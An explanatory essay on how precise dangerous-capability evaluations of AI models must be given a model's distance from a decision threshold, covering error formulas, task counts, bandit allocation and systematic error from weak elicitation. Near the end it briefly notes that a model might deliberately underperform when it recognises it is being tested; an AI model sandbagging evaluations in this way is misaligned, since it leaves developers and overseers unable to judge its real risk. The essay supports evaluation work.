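# How Close an AI Capability Is to a Decision Threshold and How Precise Its Evaluation Must Be

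## What a threshold asks of an evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before a release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. Several of them have also written down in advance a level of ability at which they must add safeguards or hold the model back. An evaluation used for such a rule only has to determine whether the model is above or below that level, so it seems to need only enough precision to answer that question. A rough test is enough for a model that is far below the level, but it could easily misclassify a model that is just below it.

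The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of how developers test, comes close to saying that an evaluation must be more precise when a model is nearer a threshold. A developer may accept a modest rise in a new model's scores without further testing if the model appears far from any threshold, because even a significant measurement error would not put it near one. This reasoning is weaker close to the threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could be real progress toward a dangerous ability.

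### Why developers tie actions to abilities

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as the process of assessing an AI system's output in a specific context, under specific constraints and usually for a specific purpose. The purpose matters most here because safety evaluations inform decisions that somebody has to make one way or the other, such as whether to release a model or restrict access to it.

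A decision threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which the prescribed action changes. A capability threshold is a decision threshold defined by what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published such policies. It describes the thresholds in them as levels at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new protections.

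OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help counts only if it goes beyond what the person could have got from the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI requires stronger security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets the model. The higher "Critical" threshold applies to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without a human. At that level, the company commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI is now rewriting the April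 2025 text, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI is not the only developer with a biology threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging consensus among member firms on a core biosafety threshold, but acknowledges that such a threshold is hard to set and test.

One reason to fix the level beforehand is planning. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) recalls that the company published the first version of its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near these levels, to help it spot progress and decide how to respond. The other reason is that people argue less honestly about a threshold once they know whose model has reached it. Gekker and colleagues make the milder point that experts should argue about a threshold while designing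 the evaluation, because the same disputes do far more damage at the final assessment.

The commitments can constrain a developer's work. In that August 2026 post, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on the model wherever stricter security controls were not yet in place. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

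### From an ability to a number

No test can directly measure "meaningful help to a novice", so OpenAI uses automated tests that measure proxies for the ability. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score that signals a model may have reached the capability threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI also uses the biology results to represent the whole category, including chemistry.

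A model can reach the indicative threshold without reaching the capability threshold, or the reverse. It might answer the troubleshooting questions well but not give a real novice enough help to succeed in the lab, or answer them poorly but help a novice in a way the test designers did not think to cover. OpenAI therefore does not treat a high score as conclusive. An internal group of leaders weighs it with other evidence and can ask for slower, more expensive tests before deciding.

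Some capability thresholds are already nearly numerical. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, a decision maker worries about software developers attacking critical infrastructure from the inside. They set the threshold at an AI system that can write code which spreads through a network and does damage 10% of the time. They want any capability threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure and to correspond strongly to the threat, and they want experts who look at the results to agree on whether the model exceeded it. OpenAI's novice threshold corresponds well to the threat but is less convenient to measure, since measuring it directly would mean watching novices try.

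### Score, error and margin

Suppose a developer has a large stock of tasks and adds extra safeguards before releasing any model that succeeds on at least 50% of them. It tests three models whose true success rates are 10%, 40% and 48%. A model's true success rate is the share of such tasks it would solve if the developer could test it on an unlimited number of them and draw out its full ability. All three models are below the threshold, but the developer doesn't know this and has only the results of a finite test to judge by.

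Evaluations often report a point score, a single number with no statement of its error. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) illustrates statistical argument with an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. That decision looks safe if the estimate is typically off by 0.01, but if it is typically off by 0.1, the score is only weak evidence that the risk is below the threshold. The example gives no figure for the error, so a reader cannot tell which case applies.

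Part of the error is luck. If the tester runs the 48% model on one batch of tasks and then on a fresh batch of the same size, the two scores will differ, because some batches happen to suit the model better. The standard error is the typical size of this random error, and it shrinks as the tester adds tasks or runs. A precise estimate is one with a small standard error. (When OpenAI writes that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", it is using the words as machine-learning researchers do, for few false alarms and few missed crossings.)

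More precise evaluations take more money and time. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of when to end a run of language-model tests, found that a precision target four times tighter required about five times more trials.

Running more trials does not remove systematic error, which pushes results in one direction. The usual worry is weak elicitation, meaning that the tester has not done enough with prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do. If the prompts are poor, testing the model on ten thousand tasks gives a very precise estimate that is too low.

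The margin is the gap between a measured result and the decision threshold, in the units of the test. If each of the three models happened to score exactly its true rate, the margins would be 40, 10 and 2 percentage points. Whether 10 points is a lot depends on the error. Manufacturers meet the same problem when they approve a production process on a limited sample of parts, and *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) sets out the standard approximation for it. Carried over to the invented test, it reads

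$$P(\text{score} \ge \text{threshold}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\text{true rate} - \text{threshold}}{\text{standard error}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a distance in standard errors into a probability. Assume a standard error of 5 points for all three models. (For the 10% model it would really be somewhat smaller on the same number of tasks.) The last column of the table repeats the sum for a test twice as precise.

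| True success rate | Distance below the threshold | Distance in standard errors | Chance of scoring 50% or more | The same chance with a standard error of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points | 8 | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 40% | 10 points | 2 | about 2% | under 0.01% |
| 48% | 2 points | 0.4 | about 34% | about 21% |

Doubling the precision makes no difference for the 10% model. For the 40% model, it reduces the risk of a wrong call from small to negligible. It also reduces the risk for the 48% model, but about one test in five would still put that model on the wrong side. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would be equally likely to land on either side however precise the test, because the formula gives $\Phi(0) = 1/2$ for any standard error. A result is borderline when its margin is no larger than its random and systematic error combined, but the table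 leaves out systematic error.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that distance sets the rigor of a test rests on five premises.

1. The developer uses the result only to choose between two actions, for instance releasing the model as it stands or adding safeguards first.
2. An error that leaves the result on the same side of the threshold changes nothing.
3. Margin and error fit on one scale, so that a tester can compare them.
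4. The tester can put a bound on the error of a rough test.
5. Landing on the wrong side costs enough to be worth avoiding.

How rigorous an evaluation must be depends on how the margin, the distance between the result and the threshold, compares with the test's error. If the result serves only to pick one of two actions, and errors that leave it on the same side of the threshold are harmless, then extra precision is useful only where it could move the result across the threshold. To check whether it could, a tester compares the margin with the largest error the rough test might plausibly have. Where the error could exceed the margin, the harm from a wrong decision is the reason to use a better test.

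This reasoning is slightly circular, because the developer uses the rough test to estimate the margin and then uses that margin to judge whether the rough test is good enough. The circularity isn't a problem as long as the tester can bound the test's error, so the argument depends heavily on premise 4.

### Doubts about each premise

Real policies offer more than two actions (premise 1). Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in certain domains. With more levels, a result far from one threshold may be borderline for the next. It is also unclear how much of a decision can rest on any single result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how far developers can rely on capability assessments for decisions about risk, and how to combine the results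 with broader models of risk.

Premise 2, that same-side errors change nothing, seems safest for the immediate decision, but such errors can still affect preparation and later assessments. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. A developer who measures 10% when the truth is 40% makes the right release decision but starts preparing too late. The Frontier Model Forum also describes assessments in which a developer clears a new model by comparing it with an earlier one already judged safe. Any error in the earlier judgement then carries over to the new one.

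In the invented test, margin and error share a scale (premise 3) because the threshold is itself a score. For novice uplift, someone has to decide what score corresponds to meaningful help, which the Frontier Model Forum counts among the most challenging parts of such assessments. Someone also has to choose a baseline for measuring that help. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, but the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question for the industry. A model that scores forty points below an indicative threshold might therefore be far from helping a novice, or close to it.

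Developers seem least willing to grant premise 4, the bound on a rough test's error. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because prompting methods and tools keep improving after the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behavior testers find is typically only a lower bound on the model's worst behavior. If a test gives only a lower bound of 10%, the true rate could be 10% or 55%.

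The consequences of a wrong call (premise 5) depend on whether it misses a capability or raises a false alarm. Gekker and colleagues weigh the risk from a missed capability against the needless restrictions and eventual loss of trust in the test that an overly strict evaluation causes. If safeguards are cheap, a developer could apply them whenever in doubt and save the expense of a precise test. OpenAI expects to reuse many of its safeguards across deployments, which would make false alarms less expensive over time. The harm from a missed crossing is also uncertain. If danger rises smoothly with ability, a model that succeeds 52% of the time is hardly more dangerous than one that succeeds 48% of the time, so wrong calls do the least harm near the threshold, where they are most likely.

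## How many tasks it takes to settle which side a model is on

The table above assumed a standard error of 5 points. Someone planning an evaluation must instead decide how often they can accept being wrong about which side of the threshold a model is on, then work out how many tasks will keep mistakes that rare. This calculation covers only random error.

This section uses the same invented test, with a threshold of 50% and models at 10%, 40% and 48%. Clearing a model means concluding that it is below the threshold and releasing it without the extra safeguards. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model that is above the threshold and a 5% chance of failing to clear one that is below it.

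### The inverse-square rule

If every task ends in success or failure, and the tasks are independent of one another, the standard error of a score depends only on the true rate $p$ and the number of tasks $n$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 48% model, the standard error is 5 points on 100 tasks and 2.5 points on 400. The last two columns of the earlier table therefore compare a 100-task test with a 400-task test.

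The developer also needs a cut-off, the highest score at which it will clear a model. A model whose true rate is exactly at the 50% threshold should get safeguards, and it is more likely to score low by luck than any other model that should get them. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026), which studies how to test whether a model exceeds a required level, calls this boundary case the least favorable one. If the developer sets the cut-off so that this model has at most a 5% chance of being cleared, any model further above the threshold has an even smaller chance.

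In a normal distribution, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the mean. At a true rate of 50% the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so the cut-off $c$ has to be

$$c = 0.5 - \frac{1.645 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The other mistake concerns a model that really is below the threshold, with true rate $p$. To clear it 95% of the time, the developer needs the cut-off to sit 1.645 of that model's own standard errors above $p$:

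$$c = p + \frac{1.645\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(0.5+\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)}{0.5-p}\right)^2$$

For the 40% model, $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6}$ is 0.490, so the numerator is 1.645 × 0.990, or 1.628. Dividing by the distance of 0.10 gives 16.28, and squaring that gives about 265 tasks. For the 48% model, the numerator is 1.644 and the distance is only 0.02, so the ratio is about 82.2, and squaring it gives about 6,760 tasks.

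| True success rate | Distance below the threshold | Tasks needed | Highest score that clears the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points | 13 | 3 tasks out of 13 |
| 40% | 10 points | about 265 | about 45% |
| 48% | 2 points | about 6,760 | about 49% |

(The 13 comes from an exact count, explained below.)

Close to the threshold, the term in the inner brackets is almost exactly 1, so the number of tasks needed is roughly 2.7 divided by the square of the distance. Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of tasks. The 48% model is one-fifth as far from the threshold as the 40% model and needs about 25 times as many tasks. A model at 49% would need about 27,000.

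A stricter limit on mistakes increases the number of tasks needed far less than being closer to the threshold does. If the developer accepts only a 1% chance of each mistake, 2.326 replaces 1.645 in the formula and the number of tasks doubles, to about 530 for the 40% model and 13,500 for the 48% model.

A tester can also use the rule to find the smallest distance that a test of fixed size can settle, which at 5% each way is about $1.645/\sqrt{n}$. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that specialized tests are expensive to write and so tend to be short, often with tens to hundreds of examples per task. Its examples include FrontierMath, a set of around 300 research-level mathematics problems, and MLE Bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions. If either had a decision threshold at 50%, the smallest distance it could settle would be about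 9.5 points with 300 items and 19 with 75, so tests of this size can't settle a two-point distance.

### Where the normal approximation fails

For the 10% model, the same formula gives 11 tasks, which is too few. Scores on a short test can only change by whole tasks, and when the true rate is 10%, they cluster near zero instead of spreading evenly around the average. With so few tasks, the tester should calculate the probabilities exactly using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries.

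With 11 tasks, a model at the 50% threshold solves three or fewer about 11% of the time, which is too often, so the cut-off has to drop to two. But the 10% model solves two or fewer only 91% of the time, short of the 95% the developer wanted. Twelve tasks fail for the same reason. With 13, a model at the threshold solves three or fewer 4.6% of the time and the 10% model does so 96.6% of the time, so both mistakes are rare enough. Fourteen tasks also work, but 15 do not, because a cut-off of three clears the 10% model slightly too rarely and a cut-off of four clears a model at the threshold slightly too often. For the 40% model, the exact count differs from 265 by a few tasks.

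The approximation fails completely when a model solves no tasks. Because the tester does not know $p$, they put the measured score into the formula for the standard error, and a score of zero gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend instead either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which gives sensible results even for success rates near 0% or 100%. For a model that solves none of 13 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 23%, which is very wide but still far below 50%.

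The error is harder to see on a test of moderate size. In simulations with 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A developer can ignore this shortfall if its model is far from the threshold, but if the model is close, the developer is taking more risk than it agreed to.

### A cut-off placed exactly at the threshold

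The developer could skip the lowered cut-offs and clear every model that scores below 50%. Placing a model on the correct side 95% of the time would then take three tasks for the 10% model, about 65 for the 40% model and about 1,690 for the 48% model. The last two figures are about a quarter of what the earlier design required.

The simpler rule needs fewer tasks because it gives up protection against the more dangerous mistake. Under this rule, the developer clears a model at exactly 50% about half the time. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove the equivalent result for factories. In their paper, "capability" means how reliably a manufacturing process produces parts within their permitted dimensions. Manufacturers summarize it in an index and commonly approve a process if the index, estimated from a sample of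 20 to 50 parts, is at least 1.33.

Jiang and Yang prove that when a process's true index equals the required value, the probability of approval tends to one half as the sample grows. This is because the estimates scatter evenly around the true value, so half of them land on each side. A larger sample does narrow the zone around the threshold where decisions are unreliable, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is another form of the inverse-square rule. The proof excludes a process centered exactly between its two limits, where the index has a kink, but a plain success rate has no such kink. Their companion paper, *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, presents the result as a consequence of standard theory, which seems right.

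The same paper also examines how often the problem arises in practice. It took 32 measurements for each of 880 part dimensions and resampled each set 5,000 times to see how often the approval decision would flip. For more than half of the dimensions, it essentially never did. About 8% had a flip rate above 20%, and their indices were close to the threshold of 1.33. Flips were negligible once the estimated index was about 0.5 or more away from the threshold. This supports the idea that a rough test is good enough for most cases and bad for a few, although AI models may not be spread around their thresholds the way machined parts are.

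Their companion paper proposes requiring a result to beat the threshold by some multiple of its standard error. The cut-offs of 45% and 49% use a multiple of 1.645. The gap between the cut-off and the threshold is called a guard band, and its proper width depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Sharing one budget among several models

Developers often have several models or versions to test and a limited budget. Statisticians study this as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines (the "arms") with unknown average payouts and must decide which to try next. In the usual version, the gambler wants to find the machine that pays best. In *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) consider a gambler who only wants to sort the machines into those that pay more than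 a set amount and those that pay less. They compare the usual version to a contest and this one to an exam with a pass mark. In AI evaluation, each arm is a model, each pull is one attempt at a task, and the set amount is the decision threshold.

Write $\Delta_i$ for the gap between arm $i$'s true average and the threshold. The difficulty of the whole sorting problem is the sum

$$H = \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

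With a budget of $T$ pulls, the lowest achievable probability of placing at least one arm on the wrong side of the threshold shrinks roughly like $e^{-T/H}$, up to constants in the exponent. Locatelli and colleagues prove that no method can make this probability shrink faster than that form allows, and that their own method achieves it.

For the three models, the terms of the sum are $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$, $1/0.1^2 = 100$ and $1/0.02^2 = 2{,}500$. The total is about 2,606, and the model at 48% accounts for 96% of it. Twelve more models at 10% would add only 75.

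Suppose the developer can run 3,000 task attempts in all and will classify each model by whether its score falls above or below 50%. If it gives each model 1,000 attempts, the 48% model's standard error is about 1.58 points. That model is 2 points, or 1.27 standard errors, below the threshold, so the developer has about a 10% chance of putting it on the wrong side. The 40% model is more than six standard errors below the threshold, so most of its 1,000 attempts are unnecessary.

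According to Locatelli and colleagues, a near-optimal split makes the number of attempts times the squared gap to the threshold equal for every model. That gives 7 attempts to the 10% model, 115 to the 40% model and 2,878 to the 48% model. The 48% model's standard error falls to 0.93 points, and its chance of being placed on the wrong side falls to about 2%. That chance rises to about 1.4% for the 40% model and 0.3% for the 10% model. Even so, the chance of misplacing any of the three drops from about 10% to a little over 3%, without adding any attempts.

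The full definition of each gap also adds a tolerance $\epsilon$, which the tester chooses. Putting an arm on the wrong side of the threshold doesn't count as an error if the arm is within $\epsilon$ of it. This formalizes the earlier doubt about whether it matters if a 48% model passes for a 52% one. A tolerance of one percentage point cuts the difficulty $H$ by more than half, from 2,606 to about 1,200.

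Drug trials have a similar structure. In the first phase of testing, doctors look for the dose whose rate of toxic effects is closest to a target, typically 33%. Garivier, Ménard and Rossi (2017), in *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging*, work out how many patients this takes if the risk of choosing the wrong dose must stay below $\delta$. For two doses $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ (standing for their average toxicity) and a target $S$, if the higher dose is known to be the more toxic and measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the number for small $\delta$ is approximately

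$$\frac{8 \ln(1/\delta)}{(2S-\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}$$

The denominator is four times the squared distance from the target to the midpoint between the two doses. The required sample size again rises with the inverse square of a distance, but only with the logarithm of how rare mistakes must be. Here, though, the doctors struggle to choose between the two doses when the target lies halfway between them, even if neither dose is near it.

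Garivier and colleagues also find that knowing the order of the doses reduces the number of patients a trial needs. When the permitted risk of error is very small, an optimal trial concentrates on the best dose and its immediate neighbors and assigns almost no patients to the rest. A developer that could assume each model in a family is more able than the last might save effort in the same way, by testing the models on either side of the threshold. However, Garivier and colleagues doubt that the saving is as large at moderate levels of risk, and a developer would have to defend the assumption for the particular ability being tested.

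### When nobody knows the margin yet

The split of 7, 115 and 2,878 tasks is based on the true gaps, but as noted earlier, a real developer can learn those only by testing.

Locatelli and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by estimating the gaps as it goes, and it doesn't need to know the total budget in advance. It tries each arm once, then gives each new attempt to the arm with the smallest value of $\sqrt{n_i}$ times the estimated gap, where $n_i$ is the number of attempts that arm has had so far. Suppose each of the three models has had 50 attempts and has scored exactly its true rate. The values are 2.8 for the 10% model, 0.71 for the 40% model and 0.14 for the 48% model, so the 48% model goes next. If its score holds steady, it gets every attempt until it has had about 1,250, and then the 40% model gets another turn.

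The paper's lower bound on the error applies even to a tester who is told every gap beforehand, so not knowing the gaps does not change how the error shrinks with the budget. It could still require many more measurements in practice, because the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of almost 200 when measurements have a standard deviation of 1.

Testing in two stages is easier to organize than choosing attempts one at a time. The tester runs a short pilot test and uses its result to decide the size of a second, longer test. Hong and colleagues provide formulas for calculating a sample size from pilot data, with medical tests as their main example.

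In the invented case, the developer might start with a pilot of 50 tasks per model and clear any model that solves 16 or fewer. A model at the 50% threshold scores that low less than 1% of the time, while the 10% model is practically certain to be cleared. The developer then sizes a second test for each remaining model from its pilot margin, using fresh tasks and allowing a 4% chance of clearing a model at the threshold, which keeps the total chance of that mistake within 5%. A 40% model that solves 20 of the 50 pilot tasks has a measured margin of 10 points and, by the formula, needs about 283 more tasks. A 48% model that solves 24 has a margin of 2 points and needs about 7,200 more.

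The pilot's estimate of the margin can be wrong. If the 40% model solves only 17 tasks by chance, its margin appears to be 16 points, and the developer orders a second test of only 107 tasks. That test fails to clear the model more than a third of the time, instead of the planned 5%. But the chance of clearing a model at the threshold is still 4%, because the cut-off for the second test depends on the threshold and the number of tasks, not on the pilot's estimate. A bad estimate of the margin therefore leads to unnecessary safeguards or another round of testing, but does not make a dangerous release more likely. This answers the circularity objection as far as random error is concerned.

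If a model solves 25 or more of the 50 pilot tasks, it shows no margin below the threshold, so the formula can't be used. This will happen with the 48% model about 44% of the time. The developer must then either add the safeguards or pay for the largest test it can afford. The developer also can't keep rerunning the second stage until the model passes, because every extra attempt gives the model another chance to pass by luck. Rules for stopping a test early have to allow for this extra chance of passing by luck too.

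### Related tasks count for less

Real test sets often contain groups of related tasks, such as ten questions about one laboratory procedure. A model that misunderstands the procedure may get all ten wrong, and the tester learns much less from this than from ten independent failures. The reasoning so far has ignored this by counting each task as a separate piece of evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a factor called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation:

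$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n}-1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average size of a group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective number of tasks. Suppose the 265 tasks that would settle the 40% model come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is $1 + 0.3 \times 4 = 2.2$, so the 265 tasks are equivalent to about 120 independent ones. That is enough to settle which side a model is on if it is about 15 points from the threshold. To settle it at 10 points, as the developer needed, would take about 583 tasks.

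The correction can be much larger on real tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured it for Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks by dividing the standard error that allows for groups by the one that ignores them. The ratio was only 1.1 on RACE-H, a set of reading-comprehension questions; 1.9 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages; and 3 on DROP, another reading test. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the standard error, so a tester using DROP would need about nine times as many questions as the simple formula gives.

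Corrections of this kind need many groups. *GYROval* treats about 50 as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to be wrong 5% of the time are wrong 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small sets of grouped questions, the corrected standard error still produced intervals with the wrong coverage. For such sets, they favor a Bayesian model of the groups.

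Treating several answers to the same task as independent tasks also makes the standard error too small. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples all the answers to a task together. Repeat runs reduce the error that comes from a model answering the same task differently on different tries, but not the error that comes from which tasks the tester happened to pick.

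Miller calculates how much repeated runs help when the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two runs per task cut the squared standard error by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Under that assumption, the 48% model would still need about 2,250 different tasks, however many times it attempted each one.

How much the choice of tasks matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeat runs are enough to estimate the first precisely. The error for the second must also include the variation from which questions were chosen, so the interval is wider.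 The wider interval suits an indicative threshold better because, although the threshold is a score on a particular test, the developer set it as a signal of something broader, such as the model's ability to help a novice with problems the test does not contain.

NIST found that estimating each question's difficulty with a statistical model can often narrow the interval, but requires more assumptions. It tested the method on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

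NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI bodies, advises evaluators to check by power analysis whether a benchmark has enough items. Power analysis, the kind of calculation made above, finds how likely a test of a given size is to detect a difference of a given size. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, requires a confidence interval or standard error beside each score, and gives full credit only if the developer also states the number of runs.

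*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. NAAIMES advises evaluators to weigh the number of items and trials against their budget, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice. As far as random error is concerned, a smaller test can be good practice for a model 40 points below its threshold, where 13 independent tasks are enough, but for a model 2 points below it, even several thousand tasks may be too few.

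## Errors that more testing does not remove

The task counts above allow only for random error. Systematic error, such as when poor prompts lower a score, remains no matter how many tasks the tester runs. It is the main threat to two of the five premises: that margin and error can be measured on one scale, and that a tester can bound the error of a rough test.

### Where systematic error comes from

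Weak elicitation can produce very large errors. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime then ran the same model with a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a task. The model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. If the benchmark had a threshold at 50%, the first result would have been 45 points below it. The error was at least 66 points, and no score can be more than 50 points below that threshold.

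OpenAI tries to keep this error small by testing a model at its most capable settings, with the best scaffolds available and in a version that almost never refuses. It also considers what access attackers would have, and may fine-tune a model for the test if it plans to release the weights (the numbers that make up the model).

Another source of error is that the test measures only a proxy for the ability that matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, gives results from four tests of laboratory skill. OpenAI uses these tests to judge whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The table shows the best score from any of the three models on each test.

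| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Best score | Margin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 31% | 55.5% | 24.5 points above | 2.7 points |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 43.5% | 10.5 points below | 4.8 points |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 84.1% | 4.1 points above | 4.7 points |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.0% | 11.6 points above | 4.0 points |

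The standard errors come from Miller's formula and treat every question as independent. The last one is too small because TroubleshootingBench asks three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures. The virology result is about nine standard errors above its threshold, and the ProtocolQA result is about two below. Adding questions is unlikely to make them agree, because the two tests measure different skills. They can't both be exact substitutes for measuring how much a model helps a novice. OpenAI treated all three models as High as a precaution, and noted that studies of people working in a real laboratory might change this conclusion.

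Thresholds also have errors, which asking the model more questions does not correct. OpenAI set the TroubleshootingBench threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends largely on how two or three people scored.

A substitute test can understate or overstate what a model can do in practice. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from the set. Attackers might get much better performance by using the model in ways the test's designers did not think of. A test scored by a program could instead overstate performance. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reports on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole than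 when a program checks it.

The choice of scoring rule can also introduce error. On the tacit-knowledge test, models sometimes refuse to answer or deliberately give an incomplete reply. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% when OpenAI counted these replies as failures and 83.8% when it counted them as successes. The threshold was 80%, so the scoring rule determined whether the model reached it. With 60 questions, the difference between the two scores is about three standard errors. If the model had tried to answer every question fully, its score would have to be between these two values, which limits the size of the error.

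Tests also become less informative near their ceiling. A common way to model this is with a logistic curve, which relates the success rate $p$ to the model's capability $C$ and the test's difficulty $D$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-D)}}$$

The curve is steep when a model solves about half the tasks and nearly flat when it solves almost all or almost none. On the flat parts, a large difference in capability changes the score very little. The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$. Dividing the standard error of the score by this slope gives the standard error of the estimated capability:

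$$SE(C) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 100 tasks, the standard error of the score's log-odds is 0.20 for a model that scores 50%, 0.33 for one that scores 10% or 90%, and 0.59 for one that scores 97%. A test therefore measures capability near the threshold most precisely if a model at the threshold would solve about half the tasks. On such a test, the estimate for a model that scores 10% is less precise, but this rarely matters because the model is so far from the threshold.

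The problem is worse when the threshold lies beyond the test's ceiling. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, which the company had chosen because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. That score is above the High threshold but gives little idea of how far Sol is from Critical. Broken tasks can also lower the ceiling. OpenAI replaced one of its tests of AI research ability partly because some problems were unsolvable under test conditions. If 5% of a test's tasks are unsolvable, no model can score above 95% without cheating, however many tasks of the same kind the tester adds.

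A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognizes that it is being tested.

### Adding an allowance to the random error

A result settles which side of the threshold a model is on only if

$$|\text{score} - \text{threshold}| > \text{random error} + \text{allowance for systematic error}$$

The allowance is the largest systematic error the tester considers plausible. Adding the two errors is more cautious than taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the usual method for independent random errors. Addition suits this case because the effect of weak elicitation does not average out.

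Suppose the tester in the invented example thinks better elicitation could raise a score by up to 15 points. With 100 tasks, the tester must also allow for random error of 1.645 standard errors, or about 8 points, so a score must be about 23 points below the threshold to show that the model is below it. A score of 10% is low enough because it is 40 points below the threshold, but a score of 40% is only 10 points below and is inconclusive. Ten thousand tasks would reduce the random error to less than 1 point, but the 40% score would still be inconclusive because better elicitation could raise it by more than 10 points.

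With this allowance, a test for a model far below the threshold can still be short, but it needs 31 tasks instead of 13. Weak elicitation might make a model whose true rate is exactly 50% score only 35% in the long run, and the cut-off has to be low enough to catch that model. By an exact binomial calculation, the developer can clear a model that solves six or fewer of the 31 tasks. The weakly elicited model at the threshold then passes 4.6% of the time, and the 10% model passes about 97% of the time.

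A rough evaluation can use few tasks, but it still needs careful elicitation. If a poor scaffold raises the plausible error to 45 points, even a score of 10% no longer shows that the model is below the threshold. The error from limited elicitation has to stay small compared with the margin between the score and the threshold.

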